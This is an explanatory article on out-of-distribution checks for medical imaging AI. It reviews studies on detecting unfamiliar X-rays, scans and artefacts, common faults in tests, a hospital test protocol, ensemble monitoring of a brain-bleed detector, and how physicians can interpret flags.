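A department with three hours to spare would choose 38, however harmful the eight misses might be. The hospital could instead weigh the harm of missing a child against the harm of false flags. Lowering the threshold from 38 to 34 catches four more children but adds 98 false flags, or about 25 per child. That is worthwhile only if missing a child does more harm than 25 false flags. Lowering it further to 20 adds about 86 false flags for each additional child caught. False flags take up staff time, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them all.

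The mouse-liver system's developers first set a limit on the miss rate, the share of diseased tissue classified as healthy, and then minimized false alarms within that limit. The system classified 0.16% of diseased tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as diseased. The developers averaged the miss rate over disease types so that good results on common, easy types would not hide failures on rare ones.

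For a safety check, it is better to set the threshold by weighing the harm of missed images against the harm of false flags. But this requires labelled examples of what the check should catch, and a miss rate measured on pacemakers is a poor guide to the miss rate on bone tumours. Setting the threshold by a limit on false flags requires only images like those the model was trained and tested on. A hospital could reasonably start with the lowest threshold that doesn't flag more images than its staff can review, then test it on examples of the images they most worry about to see which ones it misses.

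## Testing whether the check catches the images it should

To find out how many unlike images a check catches, researchers run it on images known to differ from the reference images. They have done this for mismatches ranging from hand X-rays sent to a chest model to diseases absent from the training data. Checks do very well at catching images of the wrong body part but poorly at catching unfamiliar diseases.

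### Gross mismatches

Wollek and colleagues tested CheXnet with 3,860 images from each of three public X-ray collections: one of assorted body parts, one of arms and shoulders, and one of children's hands. The table gives the average AUROC for separating these images from chest X-rays.

| Check | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Energy | 72.4% |
| Highest raw value | 72.6% |
| In-distribution voting, trained with everyday photographs | 91.3% |
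| Mahalanobis distance | 98.2% |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs and assorted X-rays | 99.9% |

In-distribution voting, their own method, adds unlike images to the diagnostic model's training data and trains the model to answer "absent" for every category on those images, including "no finding". A new image passes if at least one category scores above its threshold. The 99.9% is somewhat inflated because the collection of assorted body-part images supplied both training and test images. When the only unlike images in training were photographs, the method did worse than Mahalanobis distance, which needs no unlike images.

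The energy score's 72.4% is also far below the 96.6% that Almughamisi and colleagues measured for limb X-rays. A score's result on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on another, even when the mismatch is this obvious.

A side view sent to a model for frontal chest X-rays is slightly harder to catch. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a network to generate frontal views. For each new image, their check searches for the closest picture the network can produce and flags the image if a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two. At the best of five settings, it caught 95% of side views and flagged no frontal ones, for an accuracy of 97.5%. But accuracy fell as low as 82.5% at other settings, and they seem to have chosen the best setting by its test results, so a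 hospital that had to choose in advance could have ended up with a less accurate check. They also don't report the number of test images, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown.

Detecting gross mismatches looks close to solved for photographs of the retina. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, used 61,143 images to compare two classifiers that separate standard retinal photographs from other images, such as brain MRI, skin photographs and other types of retinal image. One was a deep network, and the other was a simpler classifier that used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both had an AUROC of 100%. On external images at the lowest resolution, the simpler classifier was right 99.9% of the time and the network 99.7%.

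A program that rejected every image would have been 96% accurate on the external test, because 14,637 of the 15,234 images were not standard retinal photographs. Two of the four external collections also appear in the list of training collections, so the test is less independent than its name suggests. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of retinal images, and both classifiers were trained on plenty of non-retinal examples.

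The simple classifier took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183. Without loading, the simple classifier took 16 milliseconds and the network took 10. A hospital server would normally keep the network in memory, so speed isn't much of a reason to prefer the simple classifier. A better reason is that an engineer can see which measurements led it to flag an image.

### A high AUROC can hide missed images

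In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a network on kidney CT and brain MRI, then gave it chest X-rays, which it had never processed. They judged three scores by how many X-rays each one caught when the threshold let 95% of the CT and MRI images pass.

| Score | AUROC | Chest X-rays caught | Chest X-rays missed |
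|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.4% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| 1 − maximum probability | 90.1% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.98% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The check missed a third of the X-rays despite an AUROC of 90%. AUROC measures how often an unlike image scores higher than a familiar one, even if both scores are below the threshold. The figures in the table imply that the missed X-rays still scored higher than between 71% and 81% of the familiar images on average, which raised the AUROC.

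Small differences in AUROC near the top of the scale can also mean large differences in missed images. In one of Kahya and colleagues' tests on pathology slides, their method had an AUROC of 93.7% and an FPR95 of 37.7% for endometrial cancer, compared with an AUROC of 98.9% and an FPR95 of 4.9% for a brain cancer. A buyer should therefore ask what share of each kind of unlike image the check catches at the threshold it will use.

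### Subtle mismatches

An early benchmark set out the pattern that later studies have mostly confirmed. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested detection methods on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They sorted unlike images into three groups:

- images unrelated to the task, such as photographs or X-rays of other body parts;
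- images of the right body part that were wrongly prepared or came from the wrong setting, such as side views or children's chest X-rays;
- correctly taken images of a disease absent from training.

Many methods handled the first two groups adequately on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. For the third, Cao and colleagues trained chest X-ray models without images of certain conditions, including nodules and collapsed lungs, and then tested whether the methods flagged images of those conditions as unfamiliar. No method was significantly more accurate than chance across all the repeated trials.

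Cao and colleagues used a stricter design than many later studies. In each trial, they tuned a method on a few kinds of unfamiliar images and tested it on other kinds. On average, the most accurate method was a simple classifier trained to separate the feature vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images. They suspect that it did well because they usually gave it three different collections of unfamiliar images to learn from.

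Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods on their OpenMIBOOD benchmarks, which use 14 datasets. They trained one model to find dividing cells in tissue images, one to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. The table shows some of their results for near-OOD images, averaged over the three models.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
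| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 96.1% | 12.0% |
| ViM (features and raw outputs) | 80.7% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, next-to-last layer | 78.6% | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 62.6% |
| 1 − maximum probability | 53.2% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 92.3% |

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the first row, which has clearly the best results, may mislead. The method was excellent when the scanner, institution and species changed along with the type of tumour. It did much worse on one set of tissue images that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in tumour type. Much of its success therefore seems to come from detecting changes in colour and texture, which early layers pick up. This could help a hospital detect images from a new scanner, but it is less helpful for detecting a new disease on a familiar scanner.

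The same method had an AUROC of only 65% for surgical smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke was often away from the instruments, and that training a network to recognise instruments does little to make it represent the background. A network trained to recognise organs might have responded more strongly to the smoke.

Output-based scores did badly because the models were often most confident when they were wrong. For example, the surgical model's "grasper" answers had an average probability of 79% on familiar videos, but 94% on videos of robotic surgery in pigs, which show different instruments.

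Another kind of check uses a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text. It compares a patient's image with written descriptions of the diagnoses it covers and flags the image if none fits well. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried this in three areas of medicine. They compared short descriptions with detailed ones that included the shape and location of lesions, and also tried tuning the check on up to 50 familiar images per diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC.

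| Familiar images | Unlike images | Short descriptions | Detailed descriptions | Detailed descriptions and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Other eye diseases | 53.9% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Retinal photographs | Ultra-wide-field images | 42.4% | 87.7% | 62.4% |
| Retinal photographs | Everyday photographs | 76.4% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Chest X-rays | COVID-19 pneumonia | 53.7% | 71.1% | 77.9% |
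| Chest X-rays | Chest CT | 75.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Chest X-rays | Everyday photographs | 62.9% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Lung tissue | Another lung cancer | 55.9% | 63.0% | 69.5% |
| Lung tissue | Colon tissue | 39.8% | 37.5% | 49.9% |
| Lung tissue | Everyday photographs | 51.9% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

Detailed descriptions helped in every test of an unseen disease, but no version was best in all tests, and several results were below chance. Ju and colleagues found that some models assigned all everyday photographs to a single medical category with high confidence. The CT result is also disappointing, because a CT slice sent to an X-ray model is a gross mismatch that a rule checking the image header would normally stop.

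In the published peer reviews of Ju and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the benchmark covers few areas of medicine and relies on everyday photographs that may not reflect real use. Ju and colleagues replied that they had included the photographs mainly for consistency with earlier work and had consulted medical experts about the other mismatches. The objection seems right about the photographs, but the results on unseen diseases are relevant to hospitals, and the best AUROC for those was 78%.

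More recent work has improved results much more for some mismatches than for others. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) combines image features from several layers of a vision-language model with the model's responses to each written description, then measures Mahalanobis distance. The familiar images were chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia. With the better of two models and eight descriptions, AUROC was 100% for everyday photographs and 99.9% for children's X-rays, but only 65.4% for adult X-rays with other findings. With the second model, AUROC for those adult X-rays was 56.8%.

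Islam and colleagues also report that, for other findings, a check set to catch 95% of the unlike images would flag about 88% of the familiar ones with the better model, which makes it useless for detecting them. Six years after Cao and colleagues' benchmark, a disease absent from training is still very hard to detect on an otherwise ordinary chest X-ray. A check is therefore unlikely to have detected the bone tumour in the Freiburg case.

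### Artefacts that look unlike the lesion

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* found that most checks were worse at detecting an unfamiliar object when its colour or brightness was unlike that of the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. This is a common exception to the natural assumption that an object is easier to detect the more it differs from what a model normally processes.

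The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many of the people counting did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to.

In the OOD study, researchers at the University of Oxford tested 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks, with 3,795 combinations of settings. Most of the images showed skin lesions, which are reddish brown on average. The researchers trained a model on skin images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then labelled images with ink or charts by colour and tested whether each method could detect them. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

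Images with black ink might differ from images with red ink in some other way, such as the clinic they came from. To rule this out, the researchers turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Most methods still detected the lesion-coloured charts better than the black ones.

A chest X-ray experiment tested whether the brightness of small squares added to new images affected how well Mahalanobis distance detected them. The researchers first trained models to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray. AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models, bright squares became harder to detect than dark ones, with an AUROC 4.3% lower.

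The size of the effect depends on the type of method. On the real skin images, methods based on the model's internal features had an average AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower for artefacts that didn't resemble the lesion than for those that did. For methods based mainly on the model's confidence, the difference was 1.5 points. Confidence is still not a better basis for a check, because the best feature-based method had an AUROC of 95.5% for charts unlike the lesion, while no confidence-based method exceeded 76% even for charts that resembled it.

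The researchers attribute this to how feature-based methods weigh differences. Skin images vary a lot in colour, so some directions in feature space have high variance, and the differences between ink colours lie mostly along these directions. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction, so even a very unusual colour adds little to the score.

Suppose, for illustration, that one feature follows colour and has a variance of 25, while another follows texture and has a variance of 1. Black ink could then be much further from the average image and still get a lower score.

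| Ink | Difference in colour | Difference in texture | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 1/25 + 9 = 9.04 |
| Black | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 100/25 + 4 = 8 |

This explains why a large difference in colour counts for so little, but the explanation may be incomplete, since black ink scores lower here only because its texture also differs less. Five methods that don't use the diagnostic model also dropped by an average of 6.8 points, although the drop varied widely among them. The features the diagnostic model has learned to use can't explain those drops.

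A hospital can't assume that an artefact the check misses is harmless to the diagnosis. For each ink colour, the researchers compared how much accuracy the diagnostic model lost with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink. The correlation was weak (r = 0.39) and based on only a handful of colours. Purple ink cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9, even though both belong to the group that checks detect less well.

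The researchers tried two remedies. First, they varied the colours of the training images at random, which helped some methods and harmed others. Strong variation also reduced the diagnostic model's accuracy by 5.5 points. Second, they found the five directions in the feature space that best separated lesion-like artefacts from the rest, and removed them from every feature vector. They found these directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink, where the gap narrowed for several feature-based methods. This is encouraging because charts and ink are different objects. But the remedy requires labelled examples of artefacts in various colours and deals only with colour. A check that ignores those five directions might also miss other differences along them.

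### Common faults in tests

A check can look better in a study than it would be in a hospital for several reasons. One is that it was tuned on the same kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) images used to test it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, examined the multi-layer Mahalanobis method that ranked first in OpenMIBOOD. The method uses examples of OOD images to weight each layer, so they tuned it on one collection at a time. Early layers got the most weight for some tissue images, middle layers for some surgical videos and later layers for everyday photographs. Even two near-OOD collections of photographs produced different weights.

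Using separate images for tuning and testing doesn't solve this if both sets show the same kinds of mismatch. Gutbrod and colleagues used separate images, but they took the tuning images for every method from the same near-OOD collections as the final test images. The 96.1% is therefore an estimate for kinds of mismatch that the developer already has examples of. The Oxford researchers reported the best of many settings for each method, so their AUROC figures are probably also higher than a hospital would get with a setting fixed in advance.

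A check may also separate images by hospital rather than by the difference it is meant to detect. If every child's X-ray comes from one hospital and every adult's from another, the check can tell them apart by contrast or by the style of the text markers. This may have helped in Islam and colleagues' test, where the children's images came from a separate collection. The adult images with other findings came from a collection that overlapped with the familiar one so much that duplicates had to be removed. On those images, AUROC was only 65.4%. Children's chests do look different from adults', so anatomy surely accounts for part of the 99.9%, but the test can't show how much.

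Foundation models, such as general pretrained encoders and vision-language models, may have already seen the test images. The Oxford researchers left them out of their study because the models' training data probably included the same public images or similar artefacts. A model trained on thousands of captioned X-rays with pacemakers may represent a pacemaker better than it would represent an implant it has never seen. Ju et al. and Islam et al. both tested pretrained vision-language models on public images, so prior exposure could have affected their results.

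The same patient can also appear in both the training and test data, which makes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images look wider than it is. Prangon and colleagues checked that no image was in both, but their public datasets had no patient identifiers, so they couldn't check for shared patients.

### A test that a hospital or manufacturer could run

A hospital can avoid most of these faults by running its own test, because it has unpublished images and knows which patient and scanner each one came from. The test could work as follows.

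1. List the mismatches that staff expect, with the help of radiographers and physicians. For a chest model, these might include other body parts, side views, children, pacemakers, a new scanner and diseases that the model has no label for. Note which ones the header rules should stop, and test those rules too.
2. Collect real examples of each type from the hospital's archive, with one image per patient. Include artefacts that are bright and dark, large and small, and both near to and far from the area that matters for the diagnosis.
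3. Collect ordinary images from the same scanners and sites as the unlike ones. If the check flags ordinary adults from the children's hospital as often as it flags the children, it is detecting the hospital.
4. Divide the list into practice types and final types, and lock the final types away. All the examples of a type must go into the same group.
5. Use the practice types to choose between scores or settings. Then fix the score, the settings and the threshold in writing.
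6. Run the check once on the final types and on ordinary images that played no part in setting it up. Report the share caught for each type, with an interval, and the share of ordinary images flagged.

If the team changes the check after seeing the final results, the image types used in that test become practice types, and the next version needs new ones for its final test. Replacing them is burdensome, but otherwise the final test gradually becomes another round of tuning.

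The table gives invented results for a chest model, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Images | Number | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other body parts | 200 | 200 | 100% | 98–100% |
| Children | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |
| Pacemakers | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Bone tumours | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |
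| Ordinary adults | 300 | 21 | 7% | 5–10% |

Across all types, the check caught 275 of the 320 unlike images, or 86%. That figure depends mostly on how many knee and hand images the hospital happened to collect. If it had collected 200 images with pacemakers and 50 of other body parts instead, the same catch rates for each type would have given 58% overall. The results should therefore be reported by type.

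Ten tumours are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to show that the check very probably doesn't catch most such tumours. Larger samples matter more when a check seems to work. If it catches 90% of the examples, the interval runs from 60% to 98% with 10 images, from 74% to 97% with 30, and from 83% to 94% with 100. Few hospitals will have 100 examples of a rare implant or tumour. A manufacturer could combine the results for each type from several hospitals, and could also check whether the catch rate differs between them.

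## Reading a flag: what it says about the model's answer

A flag means that the reference images poorly represent the attributes the check measures in a patient's image. The diagnostic model's published accuracy was measured on its test images, so it may not apply to this patient. Coleman likewise says that an outlier result from Digital Similarity Analysis indicates a gap in the training or test data and does not predict that the device will fail. Some flags occur without such a gap. With a 5% limit, the check flags about one in twenty patients from the same population as the reference images only because their images are slightly unusual.

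### What a flag does not show

The model's answer can still be right when a check flags a patient's image. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and the model is wrong about 20% of the flagged patients and 8% of the others. The model is then right about 80 of the 100 flagged patients.

| | Patients | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 72 | 828 |

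The model is two and a half times as likely to be wrong about a flagged patient as about an unflagged one, but four out of five flagged answers are right. Unflagged patients account for 72 of the 92 errors (78%) because there are so many more of them. If physicians corrected every error among the flagged patients, the overall error rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.2%. Flagged patients would account for half of all errors only if the model were wrong about 72 of the 100. The check is still useful, since 100 patients flagged at random would include only about nine errors, compared with the 20 found here.

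Some unfamiliar images are easy to answer correctly. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested a model that outlines lung tumours, and it sometimes marked nothing on unfamiliar scans. They regard this as the favourable outcome, and it is clearly the right answer for a scan of a healthy pancreas.

An unflagged answer can still be wrong. The image may be familiar but hard to read, such as a brain scan with a very faint bleed, or the check may have missed something unfamiliar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* found that whether a check detects an artefact depends partly on how closely the artefact resembles the region the model relies on. A missing flag is therefore only weak evidence that the image is familiar.

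Disease can cause a flag, but a flag isn't in itself a sign of disease. The reference images should include plenty of sick patients, and a healthy patient can be flagged because of a pacemaker or a new scanner. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) measured how far liver MRI scans lay from a model's training scans in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Six scans stood out, all from one patient with a large tumour and missing segments of the liver. The model outlined the liver well on some of the six and badly on others. When Woodland and colleagues instead scored scans by how much repeated predictions disagreed, the one that stood out had an imaging artefact. A physician could not have told from the score alone which of these causes was responsible.

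Physicians could also be wrong to assume that a patient was flagged because of their age, sex or race, even when a check flags one group more often. Suppose it flags 15% of women and 5% of men. The difference deserves investigation, but even if sex explains all of it, a third of the flagged women would have been flagged anyway, perhaps because of an unusual implant. Coleman also warns against assuming that a model will fail for a patient because their group is under-represented in its data.

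### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most OOD scores are flawed in principle. They measure either the distance between feature vectors or the model's uncertainty about which label to choose, and neither is the probability that the image comes from a different population.

To show the difference, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training did not require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the two animals' feature vectors overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

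A better distance formula can't detect a difference that the features don't capture. To find how well each network's features could separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs at best, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on feature vectors from both. A real check would not have the unfamiliar photographs to train on. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a difficult set of photographs. Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that suited one kind of unfamiliar photograph made other kinds harder to detect.

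Output-based scores also did badly, with an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 networks.

Density models have a related problem, which is that an exact model of the familiar images can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones than a badly wrong model. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature whose mean is 0 in familiar images and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a variance of 1 in both. The exact model scores values as more unusual the further they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores higher values as more unusual and reaches 92.1%. The exact model does worse because it gives high scores to familiar images with very low values, which unfamiliar images rarely have.

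For mild changes, such as images from another hospital, Li and colleagues agree with those who prefer a model that handles the images accurately to one that flags them. The two goals can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%.

These objections would be decisive against using a flag to identify a different population. They matter less if the flag is used only to show that the measured attributes are poorly represented, which a distance score does measure. They are strongest against treating an unflagged image as safe, since a bone tumour can go unnoticed for the same reason that a dog can pass as a cat. A check with its own general encoder is not limited to what the diagnostic model has learned, but the results with the very large network suggest that this reduces the problem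 without removing it.

It is reasonable to prefer models that cope with change, but a hospital can't know that a model copes with a new scanner until someone has measured its accuracy on that scanner's images, and a few correct answers are not enough. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) took 478 images that showed either a skin lesion with a ruler beside it or a breast ultrasound with annotations. They covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the model again. Some answers were right only when the artefact was present, and such an answer is no reason to trust the model on another patient's image with a ruler in it.

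It therefore makes sense to flag unfamiliar images, even if the model's answer is right, until someone has tested the model on enough similar images. If the model does well, the developer can add those images to the reference set, and the flags should mostly stop.

### How closely OOD scores track errors

Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested 16 OOD scores on two tasks: detecting images with artefacts, and detecting the diagnostic models' wrong answers, whether or not the image had an artefact. They had trained the models only on images without artefacts. The table gives the AUROC for two of the scores.

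| Images and network | Mahalanobis distance: artefacts | Mahalanobis distance: errors | 1 − maximum probability: artefacts | 1 − maximum probability: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 76.9% | 62.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 72.5% | 57.8% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 77.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 72.5% | 52.2% | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than the model's confidence at detecting artefacts, but on breast images it was hardly better than chance at detecting errors. Confidence was somewhat better at detecting errors, though none of the 16 scores exceeded 71% on that task. Confidence detected artefacts poorly because an artefact can resemble a pattern that the model associates with a diagnosis, which makes the model more confident.

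Withholding the answers with the worst Mahalanobis scores removed many images with artefacts, but the remaining answers could be less accurate than before. Withholding the least confident answers improved accuracy but left the proportion of images with artefacts about the same. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both rules. In their tests, the remaining answers were then more accurate, and fewer depended on an artefact, but the two rules together withheld more answers. When Li and colleagues combined the two kinds of score for everyday photographs, detection of unfamiliar images did not consistently improve. That doesn't contradict the recommendation, because the two rules are meant to catch different problems.

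Woodland and colleagues directly measured how the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, here the distance to the nearest neighbours, relates to the model's errors. They counted a liver scan as OOD if the model outlined the liver poorly. They compared each outline with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas (for a 3D scan, volumes). Identical outlines score 100%. An outline counted as poor if it scored below 95%, or below 80% for the second model in the table.

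| Model | Test scans | Poor outlines | AUROC for poor outlines | Correlation of OOD score with Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, MRI | 27 | 14 | 94% | −0.72 |
| Swin UNETR, MRI, with revised training data | 352 | 7 | 87% | −0.13 |
| nnU-net, MRI | 352 | 349 | 98% | −0.27 |
| nnU-net, CT | 248 | 22 | 65% | −0.21 |

The 98% depends on only three good outlines, so the correlations are more informative. Squaring them shows that distance accounted for about half the variation in Dice for the first model and between 2% and 7% for the others. Woodland and colleagues also report results from the best of many settings, which they chose using the test scans, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results.

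When "out-of-distribution" is defined by performance, it describes the model and the standard set for it as much as the image. The two models in the middle rows had the same average Dice score (90%) on the same 352 scans, yet 7 scans counted as out-of-distribution for one and 349 for the other, mainly because the cut-offs differed. It seems clearer to separate an image's similarity to the data from the model's performance on it, as a similarity check does.

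More recent work confirms that a better OOD detector is not necessarily better at deciding which answers to withhold. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They based OOD scores either on this model or on networks trained for a different task, such as recognising the scanner. They trained 160 networks, five for each combination of eight scoring methods and four tasks.

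Scores based on the scanner networks were usually best at detecting images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from less advanced scanners. Wong and colleagues then withheld the answers with the highest scores and measured the accuracy of the rest. Scores based on the original model generally worked better in this test, probably because an unfamiliar scanner doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. They conclude that detection matters most for monitoring changes in a hospital's images, while accuracy after withholding matters most for deciding which patients to refer to a clinician.

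The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did less well at detecting errors. Its own method trains the model from the start to detect its likely failures, so only a manufacturer could use it. A hospital therefore needs other evidence to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong.

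### The error rate on similar test images

The software can find the labelled test images most like the patient's, say the nearest 50, and count how many the model misread. The developer already has the model's answers for those images, so the software can do this before the model processes the patient's image.

The difficulty is choosing how many neighbours to include. The table shows the 95% Wilson interval for the model's error rate if it misread 20% of the neighbours.

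| Nearest test images | Misread | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6–51% |
| 50 | 10 | 11–33% |
| 200 | 40 | 15–26% |

Ten neighbours give only a very rough estimate of the error rate. Two hundred give a fairly precise one, but they would make up two-thirds of a test set of 300 images, the median size that Lin and colleagues found in FDA summaries, and would no longer be especially similar to the patient's image.

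The estimate is also least reliable where it is most needed, for images unlike any in the test set. If a two-year-old's X-ray is far from every test image, its 50 nearest neighbours may be small adults, and the model's error rate on small adults may not apply to the child. The software should therefore report how far away the neighbours are, and give no rate if they are too distant.

An overall rate can also hide a difference between the model's positive and negative answers. If the model has already processed the patient's image, the software can limit the count to neighbours that got the same answer, though this leaves fewer to count. The rate also depends on how common the disease was in the test set.

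Above all, the method assumes that the model makes similar mistakes on images with similar features. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that distance from the training images was a poor guide to errors, which is a reason for caution. A developer should check the estimates on held-back images. If the software estimates a 20% error rate for a group of patients, the model should be wrong about roughly one in five of them. None of the studies described here has tested this method on a diagnostic device.

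### Agreement with other models

Another option is to compare the model's answer with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks devices that look for bleeding on CT scans of the head. It consists of five neural networks with different designs, which they trained for the same task on up to 18,370 labelled scans. Each network gives a yes or no answer, and EMM reports how many of the five agree with the device. EMM needs only the answer from the device, so it works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret.

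Some evidence already supported this approach. On Woodland and colleagues' 27 MRI scans, disagreement among five networks correlated negatively with the Dice score (−0.82) and detected poor outlines with an AUROC of 96%.

Fang and colleagues tested EMM with an FDA-cleared device on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed bleeding. Their published counts fit these totals only when grouped by the device's answer rather than the true diagnosis, so the table groups them that way. The last column gives the error rates recalculated for a hospital where 5% of scans show bleeding, assuming that the device and the five networks perform as well there as in the study, both on scans with bleeding and on scans without it.

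| Device's answer | Networks that agree | Scans | Wrong answers | Error rate | Error rate if 5% of scans show bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All five | 653 | 21 | 3% | 34% |
| Bleeding | Four or fewer | 190 | 39 | 21% | 80% |
| No bleeding | All five | 964 | 117 | 12% | 1% |
| No bleeding | Four or fewer | 1,112 | 415 | 37% | 4% |

Overall, the device was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all the networks agreed and 35% of the others. That is a bigger difference than in the invented example, but at least one network disagreed on 45% of scans, which is far too many to treat as warnings. Fang and colleagues therefore lower confidence in a "bleeding" answer only if two or fewer networks agree, and in a "no bleeding" answer only if none agree.

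The last column shows that the reliability of agreement depends on how common bleeding is. Where bleeding is rare, even a unanimous "bleeding" answer would be wrong a third of the time, because there are so many scans without bleeding that a low false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms.

The benefit of the warnings also depends on how common bleeding is. At 5% prevalence, reviewing the low-confidence "bleeding" answers raised their accuracy from roughly 46% to 63%, a relative improvement of 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For "no bleeding" answers, accuracy improved by only 0.41% with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, so the extra reviews were probably not worthwhile. These estimates assume that the radiologist gets every reviewed scan right.

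EMM's main weakness is that the networks can make the same mistake as the device. All five agreed with it on 138 of its 592 wrong answers. Stanford Medicine's summary of the study, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, describes these as a small minority of cases, at 4%, but they are 23% of the device's errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement in such cases could give physicians false confidence.

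A similarity check would probably not catch many of these errors, because a faint bleed can occur on an otherwise ordinary scan. But it could detect problems that EMM might miss. If someone sent a knee CT scan to the device, all five networks might well classify it as showing no bleeding. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) calls prediction uncertainty only one part of oversight, since flawed input data and poor image quality can also undermine a model. The two safeguards therefore look complementary, although Fang and colleagues did not test them together.

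EMM also takes more work to set up. Each diagnostic task needs its own labelled scans, and performance levelled off only after about 10,000 of them. Four or five networks seem to be enough.

### Wording for a flag

The message should state what the check measured and leave the physician to judge the answer. It shouldn't use the word "error" or name a demographic group as the cause. If the software also has a reliable local error rate, it can add a sentence such as "The model misread 10 of the 50 most similar test images." An unflagged image should not get a green tick, which physicians could mistake for confirmation of the answer. A suitable message for a flagged image would be:

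> This image has features that are rare or absent in the model's training and test images, so the model's published accuracy may not apply to it. The model's answer may still be right, and this message is not a sign of disease.

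## What a physician can do after a flag

A physician who receives a flag needs to know what made the image unusual, because the cause often rules out most of the possible responses. The score doesn't show the cause, so somebody has to look at the image, its header, the patient's history and any map the check provides of the unusual area.

| Likely cause | Main clue | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
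| Wrong view or body part | The image itself | Correct the label, or send the image to the right model |
| Blur, rotation or a chest partly outside the frame | The image itself | Repeat it if a human reader would also want a better one |
| Implant or other object | The image and the patient's history | Remove the object if possible; otherwise judge whether it affects the question |
| Unfamiliar scanner or setting | Many flags from one machine | Ask technical staff to check the settings |
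| Child or unusual anatomy | Age and history | Check which patients the model was tested on |
| Unfamiliar disease | Often nothing obvious | Read the image without the model |
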